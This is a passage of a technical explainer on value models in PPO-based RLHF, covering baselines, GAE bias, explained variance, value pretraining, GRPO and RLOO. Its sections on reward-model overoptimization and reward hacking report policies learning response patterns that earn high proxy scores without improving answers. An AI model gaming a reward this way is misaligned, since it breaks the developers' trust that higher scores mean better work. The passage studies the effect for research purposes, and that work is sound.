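PPO changes the value function by changing the policy. Under the early policy, C has an advantage of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 at A, so PPO makes C more likely there. As C becomes more likely, the value of A rises from 0.5 toward 1.8, and A goes from being the worse opening to the better one. A value model that still outputs 0.5 at A is then wrong, even though the rewards have not changed.

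*V₀* (2026) calls the resulting need for constant retraining a "coupling dilemma". It proposes a general value model that takes information about a policy as part of its input and does not need retraining for each new policy.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, tested how well a strong language model can estimate values without training on the policy's returns. They gave GPT-5 partial solutions to math problems and asked how likely the model that wrote them, Qwen3-8B-Base, was to succeed. They compared its answers with the average result of several real continuations.

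GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164. It fell to 0.129 when the prompt also included the policy's size and average success rate, and an instruction to infer the policy's abilities from the partial solution. Shan and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter value model that reasons in text before giving an estimate. After learning to imitate GPT-5's reasoning, the model also had an error of 0.164 without the extra information. Training on the policy's returns reduced that error to 0.058.

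Shan and colleagues contrast this with the success of language models as judges of finished answers, and they attribute the difference to GPT-5's lack of information about the policy. The improvement from the extra information supports this explanation. But returns also teach a model which problems are hard and how to use the scoring scale, so knowledge of one particular policy can't explain the whole gap between 0.164 and 0.058.

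Value models struggle to learn even a stationary target. In a separate test, the same researchers froze the policy and trained ordinary value models, which output a number directly, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The errors were similar at every size and varied sharply between random seeds. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' larger reward models were clearly more accurate than their smaller ones.

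### Explained variance

Developers usually track a value model's fit with explained variance, which compares its errors with the overall spread of the returns:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V̂) / Var(G)

A result of 1 means the estimates account for all the variation in returns, and 0 means they do no better than a constant guess. When the result is below 0, subtracting the estimates makes the advantages noisier, as *T1* explains.

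The two policies in the toy problem show how this works. Measure explained variance at the prefixes A and B, without KL penalties:

| Value model's outputs at A and B | Policy writing the responses | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 (correct) | Early | 0.14 |
| 0.5 and 1 (out of date) | Later | −0.77 |
| 1.8 and 1 (correct) | Later | 0.47 |

The same value function outputs go from perfect to worse than useless when the policy changes. The reward model's preference accuracy is identical in all three rows because the finished responses, their scores and people's choices between them are the same.

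Preference accuracy can't measure the value model's fit because it checks only the order of two finished responses. Labelers couldn't provide a correct order for the prefixes A and B, since that order depends on the policy. Value models can be tested on ranking, but the correct order has to come from the policy's completions. Shan and colleagues ran such a test by finishing each candidate continuation several times and averaging the scores. An ordinary value model picked the better of two candidates 60% of the time, and their reasoning version did so 71% of the time.

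The 0.14 in the first row may look like a failure, but no value model could do better there. Most of the variation comes from the policy's later choice between C and D. This means that explained variance is hard to compare across policies or tasks, although its sign is informative. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, prove that a value model gives less noisy advantages than the average return of the batch exactly when its explained variance is positive. (The proof assumes λ = 1 and a single reward at the end.)

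During PPO training on the puzzle game Sokoban, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps, and the policy's success rate was low and unstable. Using the batch average whenever explained variance was zero or negative raised Sokoban success from 31% with ordinary PPO to 60%, and accuracy on math problems from 37% to 42%.

Well-trained value models can reach much higher explained variance. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trained models to use tools, it ended at 0.79 on held-out responses for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

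Explained variance can be high even when the value model has problems. It ignores any constant error, so a value model whose estimates are all 5 too low scores the same as a perfect one, even though its squared error is 25 higher. It can also be high when the value model has mostly learned which prompts are easy. Li and colleagues found that their standard value model got better at distinguishing successful responses from failures during training, while its estimates within each response became flatter.

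A value model can predict returns accurately even when the policy is bad. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports explained variance above 0.95 late in runs of a PPO variant, after the policy's reward had collapsed.

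## How errors in each model affect the trained policy

Changing the reward model changes what PPO trains the policy to do. The value model doesn't affect that goal, but in practice a bad one can prevent a training run from reaching it.

### An objective with no value estimate in it

PPO-based RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) ]

where the prompts come from the training set and the policy writes the responses. The reward model's score is in the formula and the value model's estimate is not. The best policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). In the toy problem with β at 0.1, it writes AC 99.98% of the time, whatever a value model outputs at A or B.

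The training code can't compute the gradient of J exactly for a language model, so it estimates the gradient from sampled responses. These estimates are noisy, which is why PPO uses a value model.

### Why a baseline cancels

Lambert derives the gradient from the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, which gives

∇J = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) ]

In words, each sampled token becomes more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Now subtract a baseline b(sₜ) from each return. At a prefix s, the subtracted term has this average over the policy's possible next tokens:

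Σ_y π(y | s) b(s) ∇log π(y | s) = b(s) Σ_y ∇π(y | s) = b(s) ∇ Σ_y π(y | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their sum has zero gradient. The proof only requires b(s) to be the same number whichever token the policy picks next, so b(s) doesn't have to be a good estimate of anything. The GAE paper proves a slightly more general version, in which the baseline can depend on everything sampled before that token.

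The toy problem shows how the baseline affects the number of responses needed to estimate the gradient, which the proof does not cover. For the early policy, the table gives the gradient for a single parameter, the log odds of opening with A rather than B, with three baselines at the bare prompt. The last column is the number of responses needed to reduce the standard error to half the size of the gradient.

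| Baseline | Expected gradient | Standard deviation per response | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (the true value) | −0.125 | 0.31 | 24 |
| 0 | −0.125 | 0.48 | 60 |
| 100 | −0.125 | 49.6 | about 630,000 |

With all three baselines, the update lowers the probability of A by the same amount on average. But with a baseline of 100, a batch of 512 responses would be nearly useless because the noise would be much larger than the gradient.

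The proof still holds when PPO multiplies the advantage by the probability ratio ρₜ, because ρₜ averages to 1 over the old policy's choices. But clipping interferes with it, because whether PPO clips a token depends on the sign of its advantage, and a different baseline can flip that sign. The cancellation is therefore exact for the first update on each batch, when every ratio is 1, and approximate for later updates.

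### When a wrong value model biases the gradient

The proof covers only the estimate at the current prefix, V̂(sₜ). With λ below 1, GAE also uses the estimates at later prefixes, which depend on the token the policy has just chosen. Schulman and colleagues show that the estimated gradient is biased only if λ is below 1 and the value model is inaccurate.

For the early policy, the expected gap between the estimated advantages of A and B is

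(1 − λ)(V̂(A) − V̂(B)) + λ(0.5 − 1)

The value estimate at the bare prompt is a baseline, so it cancels out of the advantage gap between openings A and B. If V̂(A) is 0.5 and V̂(B) is 1, both correct, the gap is −0.5 for every λ. If the value model instead overrates A at 1.8, the gap is still −0.5 with λ at 1 but shrinks to −0.435 with λ at 0.95. With λ at 0.5, the gap is +0.15, so PPO would make A more likely even though it is the worse opening.

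A setting of 0.95 looks safe here only because the score arrives one step after A. If nine filler tokens separate A or B from the second choice, and the value model keeps its estimates of 1.8 and 1 until that choice, the weight on the real return falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the gap becomes slightly positive.

Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because more samples reduce noise but don't remove bias. Even with unlimited samples, a biased policy update can lead to a solution that isn't even a local optimum. In PPO the value model keeps training, so the bias can fade as its estimates improve, but the policy may already have gone wrong by then.

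### Three replacements

If λ is 1 and the value model always outputs zero, each token's advantage is the return that followed it. In the toy problem, this adds some noise (60 responses instead of 24), but AC remains the best response.

Next, we replace the value model with an average. We sample several responses to each prompt and use the mean score of the others as the baseline for each one. The responses are independent of one another, so the proof still applies and AC is still the best response.

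Finally, if we keep the value model but replace the reward model with one that scores AC at 0 and AD at 2, the best policy now writes AD almost every time. A perfect value model would make things worse from the labelers' point of view, because it would help PPO reach AD sooner.

Some changes to the reward model don't have this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks all outputs correctly, so optimizing it can't cause a systematic decline in quality. The constant cancels for the same reason a baseline does. It can even differ between prompts, so it does no harm that comparisons leave it undetermined. Errors are harmful when they favor some responses to a prompt over others.

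### Over-optimizing an imperfect reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this harm in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of these pairs to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then ran PPO against the proxies.

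The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Write D for the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, and d for its square root. For PPO, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d (c₁ − c₂ log d)

with two fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = c₁/c₂ − 1. The constant c₁ hardly depended on the proxy's size, and c₂ was smaller for larger proxies, so a larger reward model let the policy move further before quality fell.

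Random noise in the proxy can't fully explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the score is real, so quality still rises, though more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after added length stops improving the answers.

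"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty didn't solve overoptimization. The penalty stopped the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given KL divergence it didn't raise the score from the gold reward model, which stood in for human preferences. The paper cautions that this result may depend on its hyperparameters.

The same rise and fall appeared with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy reward model scores highest. Best-of-n has no value model, so value-model errors can't be the cause.

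Later work with PPO found that retraining the reward model reduces over-optimization but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, some remained after four rounds under every design tested. Restarting each round from the supervised model was the robust choice. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimization, even with a better reward model.

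In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) measured the damage in 4-billion-parameter policies trained to write stories. They used online direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a judge model picks the better of two new responses and the loss makes the winner relatively more likely. This method has no value model either. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings.

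The policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460 when trained with a judge that reasoned before each verdict. It peaked at 961 with a judge of the same size that answered directly, even though the reasoning judge was more accurate on held-out pairs of human-written stories. The direct judge produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings.

I would not read this as a verdict against reasoning judges.

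The two judges were also trained differently. The gold judge is itself a direct-answer model and may be biased toward other direct-answer models, and a smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. The fall from 803 to 501 is harder to dismiss because the same gold judge rated the same policy at both points.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

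√min(log M, D)

where M is the number of comparisons and D is the allowed KL divergence. They model optimization as picking the best of many candidates whose quality follows a normal distribution. The best of N such candidates beats the average by about √(2 log N) standard deviations. A divergence of D allows a choice among roughly e^D candidates, and M comparisons are enough to rank about √(2M) of them. Past the point where log M is the smaller term, further optimization has no more information to use.

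The experiments testing the part about data used proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Without label noise, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √log M, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and nobody has yet checked the formula with PPO.

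### Training without a value model

RLOO and GRPO put the second replacement into practice. For a prompt with K sampled responses and returns G₁ to G_K, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) gives response i the advantage

Advᵢ = Gᵢ − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} Gⱼ

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the mean of the whole group, including Gᵢ itself. This breaks the independence that the proof needs, but *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that the result is just the RLOO advantage multiplied by (K − 1)/K. If four responses score 2, 0, 1 and 1, RLOO gives the first an advantage of 1.33 and GRPO gives it 1.

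The original GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The baseline proof doesn't cover this division, which gives extra weight to prompts whose responses all score about the same.

Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage. If the early policy writes AC, A gets the same credit as C, although A is the worse opening and C made up for it. Other samples correct this on average, but the updates are noisier.

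Removing the value model can have very little effect on accuracy. Shan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems with several methods that differed only in how they computed advantages. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 50.2% with GRPO and 49.9% with RLOO, which have no value model, and 50.4% with VC-PPO, a version of PPO with a pretrained value model. The reward can't be removed in the same way, because GRPO and RLOO compute advantages by comparing the rewards of different responses.

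Training with a bad value model can produce a worse policy than training without one. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to solve Sudoku puzzles one cell at a time. They set λ to 1, so the value model's errors could add noise but not GAE bias, and pretrained the value model for only 20 steps. The policy earned less reward than it did when the group mean replaced the value model. They suspect that poor early estimates slowed the policy's learning and that the delay compounded. This fits the Sokoban runs of Pan and colleagues, in which replacing unhelpful value estimates with a batch average nearly doubled the success rate. With λ below 1, a badly initialized value model can also make long answers shrink sharply.

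### Why value models came back in 2026

Group averages also have drawbacks. Training has to wait for the slowest response in each group, which slows it down when some responses run to tens of thousands of tokens. Larger groups also bring diminishing returns. For a task that the policy solves half the time, Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that going from 8 responses to 16 cuts the baseline's standard error only from 0.19 to 0.13, while halving the number of different tasks in a batch of fixed size. A value model can work from a single response and give each token its own advantage, so several research teams have tried to build better value models.

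The smallest change is the categorical critic in *Start Classifying*, the value model that predicts a distribution over possible values. For each return, its training target spreads probability over the neighboring values in a bell curve. The spreading matters. When the target put all its weight on one value, average accuracy was 14.9%, slightly worse than with ordinary PPO. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 38.5% with ordinary PPO to 48.1% with the bell curve. (The untrained model managed 40.7%, so ordinary PPO had made this measure slightly worse.)

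The paper attributes the gain partly to better calibration. Suppose the policy succeeds from some prefix 10% of the time, but the value model outputs 0.4 instead of 0.1. A success then gets an advantage of 0.6 instead of 0.9, and each failure gets −0.4 instead of −0.1. The error cancels over enough samples, but a batch with no successes pushes down the probability of its tokens four times as hard as it should.

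Shan and colleagues used a generative critic, a value model that reasons in text and scores each partial solution's chance of success from 0 to 10. They argue that an ordinary value model can't carry out the step-by-step computation that some value functions require, because it has to answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers. The generative critic's error fell as the model grew, unlike the ordinary value model's.

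| Work | New value model | No value model | Ordinary value model | New value model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Start Classifying* | Categorical | 16.0% (DAPO, a GRPO variant) | 15.9% | 18.7% |
| Shan and colleagues | Generative | 50.2% (GRPO) | 50.4% | 51.9% |

The figures are average accuracies on math problems, and the two rows use different policies and tests. The generative critic led by 1.5 points but needed about 2.1 times as much computation per step as standard PPO, and GRPO still did better on one of the six benchmarks. The categorical critic looks like the better tradeoff, since it changes only the value model's output layer and loss.

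Shan and colleagues also argue that value models resist reward hacking, because their estimates "don't change the optimized objective in expectation". They contrast value models with process reward models, whose scores for intermediate steps are added to the reward. The argument is sound for their set-up, where λ is 1, but it would fail if the training code used value estimates as reward.

### Showing the value model the answer

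*Le Critique* takes the baseline proof furthest with privileged value functions, which receive information during training that the policy never sees, such as the solved Sudoku grid. An ordinary value model has to work out much of the puzzle to tell whether a half-filled grid can still succeed, but a privileged one only has to compare the grid with the solution.

Extra information is safe to give the value function if, given the prefix, it is independent of the token the policy writes next. A reference solution meets this condition because it existed before the response did. The other responses in a group and their scores also meet it. Later tokens of the same response and that response's own score do not, because they depend on the token whose advantage is being estimated.

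Venkatraman and colleagues tested this in four settings: Sudoku, a program-reasoning task, and a mixture of generated puzzles, run both with and without groups. The privileged value model beat the ordinary one in all four, with the largest gain on Sudoku, and beat the group mean in the three settings where they were compared. In the program-reasoning task, the privileged model saw the other three responses and their scores but no solution. It still did better than the group mean, while the ordinary value model did slightly worse. Each experiment used two or three random seeds, and the value models needed more computing power than the group mean.

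Their other proposal, TETHER, is a weighted average of the RLOO baseline and an ordinary value estimate. The value model's weight starts at zero and increases with how well its estimates predicted returns in earlier batches. TETHER beat the ordinary value model on all four tasks tested, but trailed the group mean on Sudoku.

Lowering λ from 1, where the gradients are unbiased, to about 0.9999 clearly improved the policy's reward on the generated puzzles, with both ordinary and privileged value models. At that setting, the final score still has a weight of about 40% at the first token of an 8,192-token response. The reduction in noise apparently outweighed the small bias, at least over two seeds.

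Giving the value model the solved grid can improve its estimates without changing the policy's objective. With λ = 1, a wrong grid would make the value estimates worse and the advantages noisier, but the policy would still earn its reward for correct digits. If the scoring program used the same wrong grid, it would train the policy to fill in the wrong digits.

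## Starting the value model from the reward model's weights

When the value model starts PPO as a copy of the reward model, the two have the same weights only at the start, because PPO then updates the value model but not the reward model.

Copying weights from one model to another is common in RLHF and rarely means the models have the same purpose. Stiennon and colleagues started both the policy and the reward model from the same supervised summarizer, though the policy writes summaries and the reward model scores them.

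The value model's starting weights matter in practice because the policy learns from the value model's estimates from the first batch onward. Poor initial estimates can harm the policy before the value model learns better ones. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the starting weights wouldn't matter.

### Why developers copied the reward model

Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues later compared this with two separate networks, which reached clearly higher reward but needed more memory. Separating the networks also let them start the value model from the reward model. Their experiment tested the separation, so it gives little information about which starting weights are best.

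Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size and initialized the value function from its weights, so even the 175-billion-parameter policy trained with a much smaller value model. Larger reward models could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was unstable, which made them worse starting points for the value function. Using 175-billion-parameter reward and value models would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed.

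Huang and colleagues write that starting the value model from the reward model's weights can greatly improve the policy's first gradients and reduce the policy's drift during training. They credit this claim to Noukhovitch and colleagues.

Copying the reward model's weights gives the value model less of a head start than one might expect. The value model's estimate for a prefix is its output at the prefix's last token. Human comparisons train the reward model's output only at the end token, where PPO never uses the value model's output. The value model therefore starts with untrained outputs at all the earlier tokens, but it also inherits the reward model's internal representation of the text, which probably contains useful information about quality.

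### Similar results from different starts

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested this initialization in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, using PPO and a learned reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model. They suspected that the reward model was a "less-than-perfect choice" for starting the value model because it scores whole responses, while the value model has to give feedback at every step.

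They compared this approach with two alternatives. One started the value model from the supervised fine-tuned model, with a randomly initialized output layer. The other used value pretraining, which trains the value model alone until its prediction loss is close to zero, then starts updating the policy.

Value models initialized from the reward model and from the fine-tuned model converged to similar results. The choice mainly affected numerical stability early in training, which pretraining improved. By contrast, starting the policy from a model without supervised fine-tuning failed badly.

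This evidence is a set of training curves for one model size, so it can't rule out small differences in final policy quality. It does suggest that PPO can recover from either starting point in ordinary dialogue training. Zheng and colleagues still recommended value pretraining, in place of the usual practice of slowly raising the learning rate at the start of PPO.

### PPO's collapse on long math answers

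Two years later, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) reported a much worse outcome in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, which studied models that write a long chain of thought before answering. When they started the value model from a reward model, PPO made the responses much shorter and the answers less accurate.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 32B, an open language model, which was first fine-tuned on a few dozen examples of the required format. The training problems came from past years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and also included some artificial problems. A rule-based verifier checked only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. There was no KL penalty, and λ was 0.95 in the baseline.

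The verifier had no obvious reason to prefer short answers, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages. Tokens near the beginning of a response tended to have higher advantages than later ones. They traced this to the value model's outputs, which were lower at earlier positions, and proposed two changes:

1. Value pretraining: they freeze the policy, sample responses from it and train the value model on full returns, with λ at 1. They save the result and use it to start PPO. (They write that value loss and explained variance should both become low, but this must be a slip, because explained variance rises as the fit improves.)
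2. Separate λ values: during PPO, the value model's targets use λ = 1, while the policy's advantages keep a lower λ.

They call PPO with both changes VC-PPO, for value-calibrated PPO. The table shows its results with a context limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Method | Average AIME accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| PPO with value pretraining | 29.4% | 66.7% |
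| VC-PPO (pretraining and separate λ values) | 41.9% | 76.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 63.0% |

After pretraining, response length no longer collapsed. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, also rose from 38.7% with plain PPO to 48.6% with VC-PPO.

With a 16,000-token limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%, but GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA. VC-PPO's lead on AIME may not generalize, since it led by only 0.2 points in the later comparison by Shan and colleagues, which used a smaller model and other math tests.

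The amount of value pretraining also mattered. Yuan and colleagues compared policies after 100 steps of PPO. AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suggest that the value model may overfit after 100 pretraining steps. The evidence for this is weak, because a year's AIME papers contain only 30 problems and the other measures hardly changed between 100 and 150 steps. The improvement from 50 to 100 steps is more convincing, since it appeared on every test they report.

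During pretraining, the value loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the value model learning the range of the returns, and the slow phase as learning which tokens lead to better outcomes. This would explain why a brief warm-up isn't enough.

### How low estimates make stopping attractive

Yuan and colleagues argue that the high advantages at early positions made the policy favor early tokens, and therefore shorter responses. This explanation is missing a step. If the value model's estimate at a prefix is too low, the advantage of every possible next token rises by the same amount. As with any baseline error, this increase cancels on average in the policy gradient.

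Value estimates that are too low can distort the choice between ending the response and continuing it. If the policy writes the end token, it gets the actual reward. If it writes any other token and λ is below 1, its estimated return depends partly on the value model's estimates at later prefixes, so continuing looks worse than it is when those estimates are too low.

For example, suppose the policy is partway through a math problem. If it stops now, it will be right 40% of the time, for an expected reward of −0.2. If it writes one more token and then another 100, it will be right 60% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.2. The value model outputs −2 at every later prefix. With GAE, the expected return credited to continuing is

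(1 − λ¹⁰⁰) × (−2) + λ¹⁰⁰ × 0.2

The estimate at the current prefix cancels when we compare the two choices, so the table leaves it out.

| Policy's λ | Estimate at later prefixes | Return credited to stopping | Return credited to continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 (correct) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | −2 (too low) | −0.2 | −1.99 |
| 1 | −2 (too low) | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Only the middle row favors stopping. In that row, the actual reward after continuing has a weight of 0.6%, and the remaining weight is on the value model's low estimates. With λ at 1, the same low estimates are only an error in the baseline, which makes the updates noisier but doesn't favor shorter responses on average.

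Low value estimates can even lead PPO to reinforce stopping after a wrong answer. If the value model outputs −2 just before the end token and the verifier gives a reward of −1, the end token's advantage is −1 − (−2) = +1.

This mechanism works only if the untrained outputs are too low, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee. If they were too high, the same calculation would favor continuing. Yuan and colleagues observed low outputs in their value model, and Huang and colleagues observed them in the token scores of their reward models.

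Using a verifier also complicates the diagnosis. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model usually provides both the rewards and the value model's starting weights, so rewards and values begin on the same scale. Here the verifier's rewards were always 1 or −1, while a reward model's scores can have any zero point. The value model's outputs could therefore have been too low everywhere, even without the trend across positions. Pretraining corrects both problems, so its success doesn't show which one did more damage.

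For the same reason, the experiment applies to RLHF only by analogy. A reward model trained on human preferences may have supplied the value model's starting weights, but it didn't score the policy's answers.

### Can any value function be used without adding bias?

Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can safely use a value model trained with a different λ. They conclude from a derivation that no value function, however inaccurate, makes the policy gradient more biased.

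This claim is too strong. The derivation writes the advantage as a weighted average of returns over different numbers of steps, minus the value model's estimate at the current prefix. It then drops that estimate, which is valid because it is a baseline. But the shorter returns still include the value model's estimates at later prefixes, and by the GAE condition, errors in those estimates are harmless on average only when the policy's λ is 1.

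Yuan and colleagues recommend values from 0.95 up to but not including 1. If an arbitrary value function added no bias at those settings, starting the value model from the reward model's weights couldn't have biased the policy toward short responses.

A weaker version of the claim is correct. Changing λ in the value model's targets doesn't change the value function the model should learn, so a model trained on full returns can be used to compute advantages with a lower λ. If its estimates are accurate, the lower λ causes no bias.

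Their experiments suggest that some bootstrapping is worth the risk after pretraining. They kept λ at 1 for the value model's targets and varied it for the policy:

| Policy's λ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AIME accuracy | 34.3% | 41.3% | 41.9% | 29.4% |

The unbiased setting, λ = 1, did worst, presumably because full returns made the policy's updates too noisy. This weakens the case for using λ = 1 on every long-answer task. Once the value model is reasonably accurate, a lower λ can reduce noise enough to justify a small bias.

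In the table, the run with value pretraining alone and the λ = 1 run have identical scores on both AIME measures and on GPQA. They may be the same training run, with λ at 1 for both the policy and the value model. If so, the 12.5-point improvement to 41.9% came from adding bootstrapping to the policy's advantages, and doesn't show that removing bootstrapping from the value model's targets helped.

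### Value pretraining in VAPO

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test, by several of the same ByteDance researchers. They combined seven changes to PPO and then removed them one at a time. They again started from Qwen2.5 32B and a value model copied from a reward model, and pretrained the value model for 50 steps.

The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for plain PPO and 50 for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Without value pretraining, it scored 11, the largest drop from removing any single component, and the responses collapsed as they did under plain PPO. Without separate λ values, it scored 33. This result supports using full returns as value targets more clearly than the earlier paper does.

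The run without pretraining still trained the value model on full returns. These correct targets weren't enough, because the value model needed time to fit them and the policy was already learning from the value model's estimates during that time.

*VAPO* also adjusts the policy's λ to the response length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

For an 8,000-token response, this gives λ = 0.9975, so the final reward's weight at the first token is 0.9975⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about two billionths. The weight is nearly the same for any long response, because l appears both in the exponent and in λ. Early tokens therefore still depend almost entirely on the value model, which helps explain why pretraining mattered so much. Replacing this formula with a fixed λ lowered the score to 45.

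The two ByteDance studies compare value models initialized from the reward model's weights, with and without pretraining. They show that pretraining helps, but not that the reward model's weights are a worse starting point than other weights when there is no pretraining.

### A cold start without a reward model

The terminal-agent study *T1* shows that a value model can start badly even when training uses no reward model. Its rewards come from programs that check the agents' work. In one run, the policy and the value model both started from Qwen3.5, a 122-billion-parameter language model, and the value model was given a new output layer.

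Explained variance began at −33.6, which means the variance of the value model's errors was 34.6 times the variance of the returns. Explained variance was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps.

For the main run, the researchers reused only the weights of a value model that had already trained alongside another policy for one pass through about 15,000 tasks. They recalibrated it on two batches before training the new policy. Its explained variance never went negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

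Unlike in Yuan and colleagues' pretraining, the policy was also learning during this warm-up. The main run also used different tasks and rewarded the number of tests passed, whereas the warm-up tasks were scored only as pass or fail. Some of what the value model had learned evidently carried over.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks, the cold-started run's agent improved from 43.8% to 47.2%, while the main run's agent improved from 49.4% to 64.0%. The runs also had different rewards, training tasks and starting policies, so comparing them isn't a fair test of the warm-up.

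*T1* uses λ = 1, so even very inaccurate value estimates should add noise without biasing the policy toward stopping. The policy in the cold-started run did improve a little, which is consistent with this prediction, though a controlled test would change only λ.

Better value estimates didn't always produce a better policy. In tests with a 27-billion-parameter model, explained variance improved from −39 to 0.11 when researchers raised the value model's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's, but reward stayed flat. The researchers concluded that the tasks and their pass-or-fail rewards were limiting progress. When nearly every attempt at a hard task gets zero, an accurate value model can only predict values near zero.

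The warmed-up value model made it practical to use one attempt per task, which matters when a single batch takes hundreds of hours of simulated computer time. A GRPO run with the same reward and hardware budget scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while the main PPO run scored 56.2% after 10.

### Why shorter responses were more forgiving

Response length explains much of the difference between the older and newer findings. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, and those in Huang and colleagues' reproduction had at most 53, while Yuan and colleagues allowed responses of thousands of tokens.

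Response length affects how quickly a value model can correct poor initial estimates. Suppose every estimate is too low by the same amount and the targets use λ = 0.95. After one perfect fit to these targets, the estimate just before the end token is correct, but 93% of the error remains after the first token of a 53-token summary. Each further fit moves the correction back by about 20 tokens on average. Halving the error near the start takes roughly three fits for the summary and about 400 for an 8,000-token answer.

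These numbers come from treating each prefix separately. A real network generalizes between prefixes, so it could correct a shared error faster, but it also won't fit each batch perfectly. The contrast is still large. Huang and colleagues trained on nearly 2,000 batches, which left plenty of time to recover from a poor start.

Response length can't be the whole explanation, since Ouyang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 1,000 tokens and still trained successfully with a value model initialized from the reward model. Their KL penalty may have helped by keeping the policy close to its starting point while the value model improved. Zheng and colleagues found this penalty critical for stable training, whereas Yuan and colleagues had turned it off.

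Learned reward models can also score longer responses higher, which may hide a bias toward stopping. When human editors improved a summary by shortening it, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, plain PPO also started the value model from the reward model, but the policies that collapsed wrote longer responses, with patterns that earned high scores without making the answers better.

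The older and newer recommendations are therefore compatible. Zheng and colleagues' preferred version of PPO (2023) starts the value model from the reward model and pretrains it before the policy changes.

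## Using value estimates as rewards

PPO can often correct a poorly initialized value model during training. Using an estimate of future success as the policy's reward is harder to recover from because it changes the policy's training objective.

Using value estimates as rewards is attractive because an estimate is available after every step, while an outcome reward arrives only once, at the end of a response that may be thousands of tokens long. The usual definition of a reward allows the reward to come from a model that estimates the chance of success. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, defines the reward as a function of the current context and the next token, computed by either a fixed rule or a trained model.

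### Counting one success many times

If a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a value of 0.8 means an estimated 80% chance of success. This estimate already includes all expected future reward, so giving it as a reward after every reasoning step counts the same possible success repeatedly. An answer with a value of 0.8 at every step receives 4 over five steps and 8 over ten, with the same chance of being correct. Ten steps at 0.5 total 5, more than five steps at 0.8, even though the answer is less likely to be correct.

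PPO maximizes the sum of the rewards, so positive estimates encourage extra steps and negative ones encourage stopping early. Shifting the zero point by adding 5 to every score is harmless when each response gets one score, but adding 5 to the reward at every step encourages longer responses.

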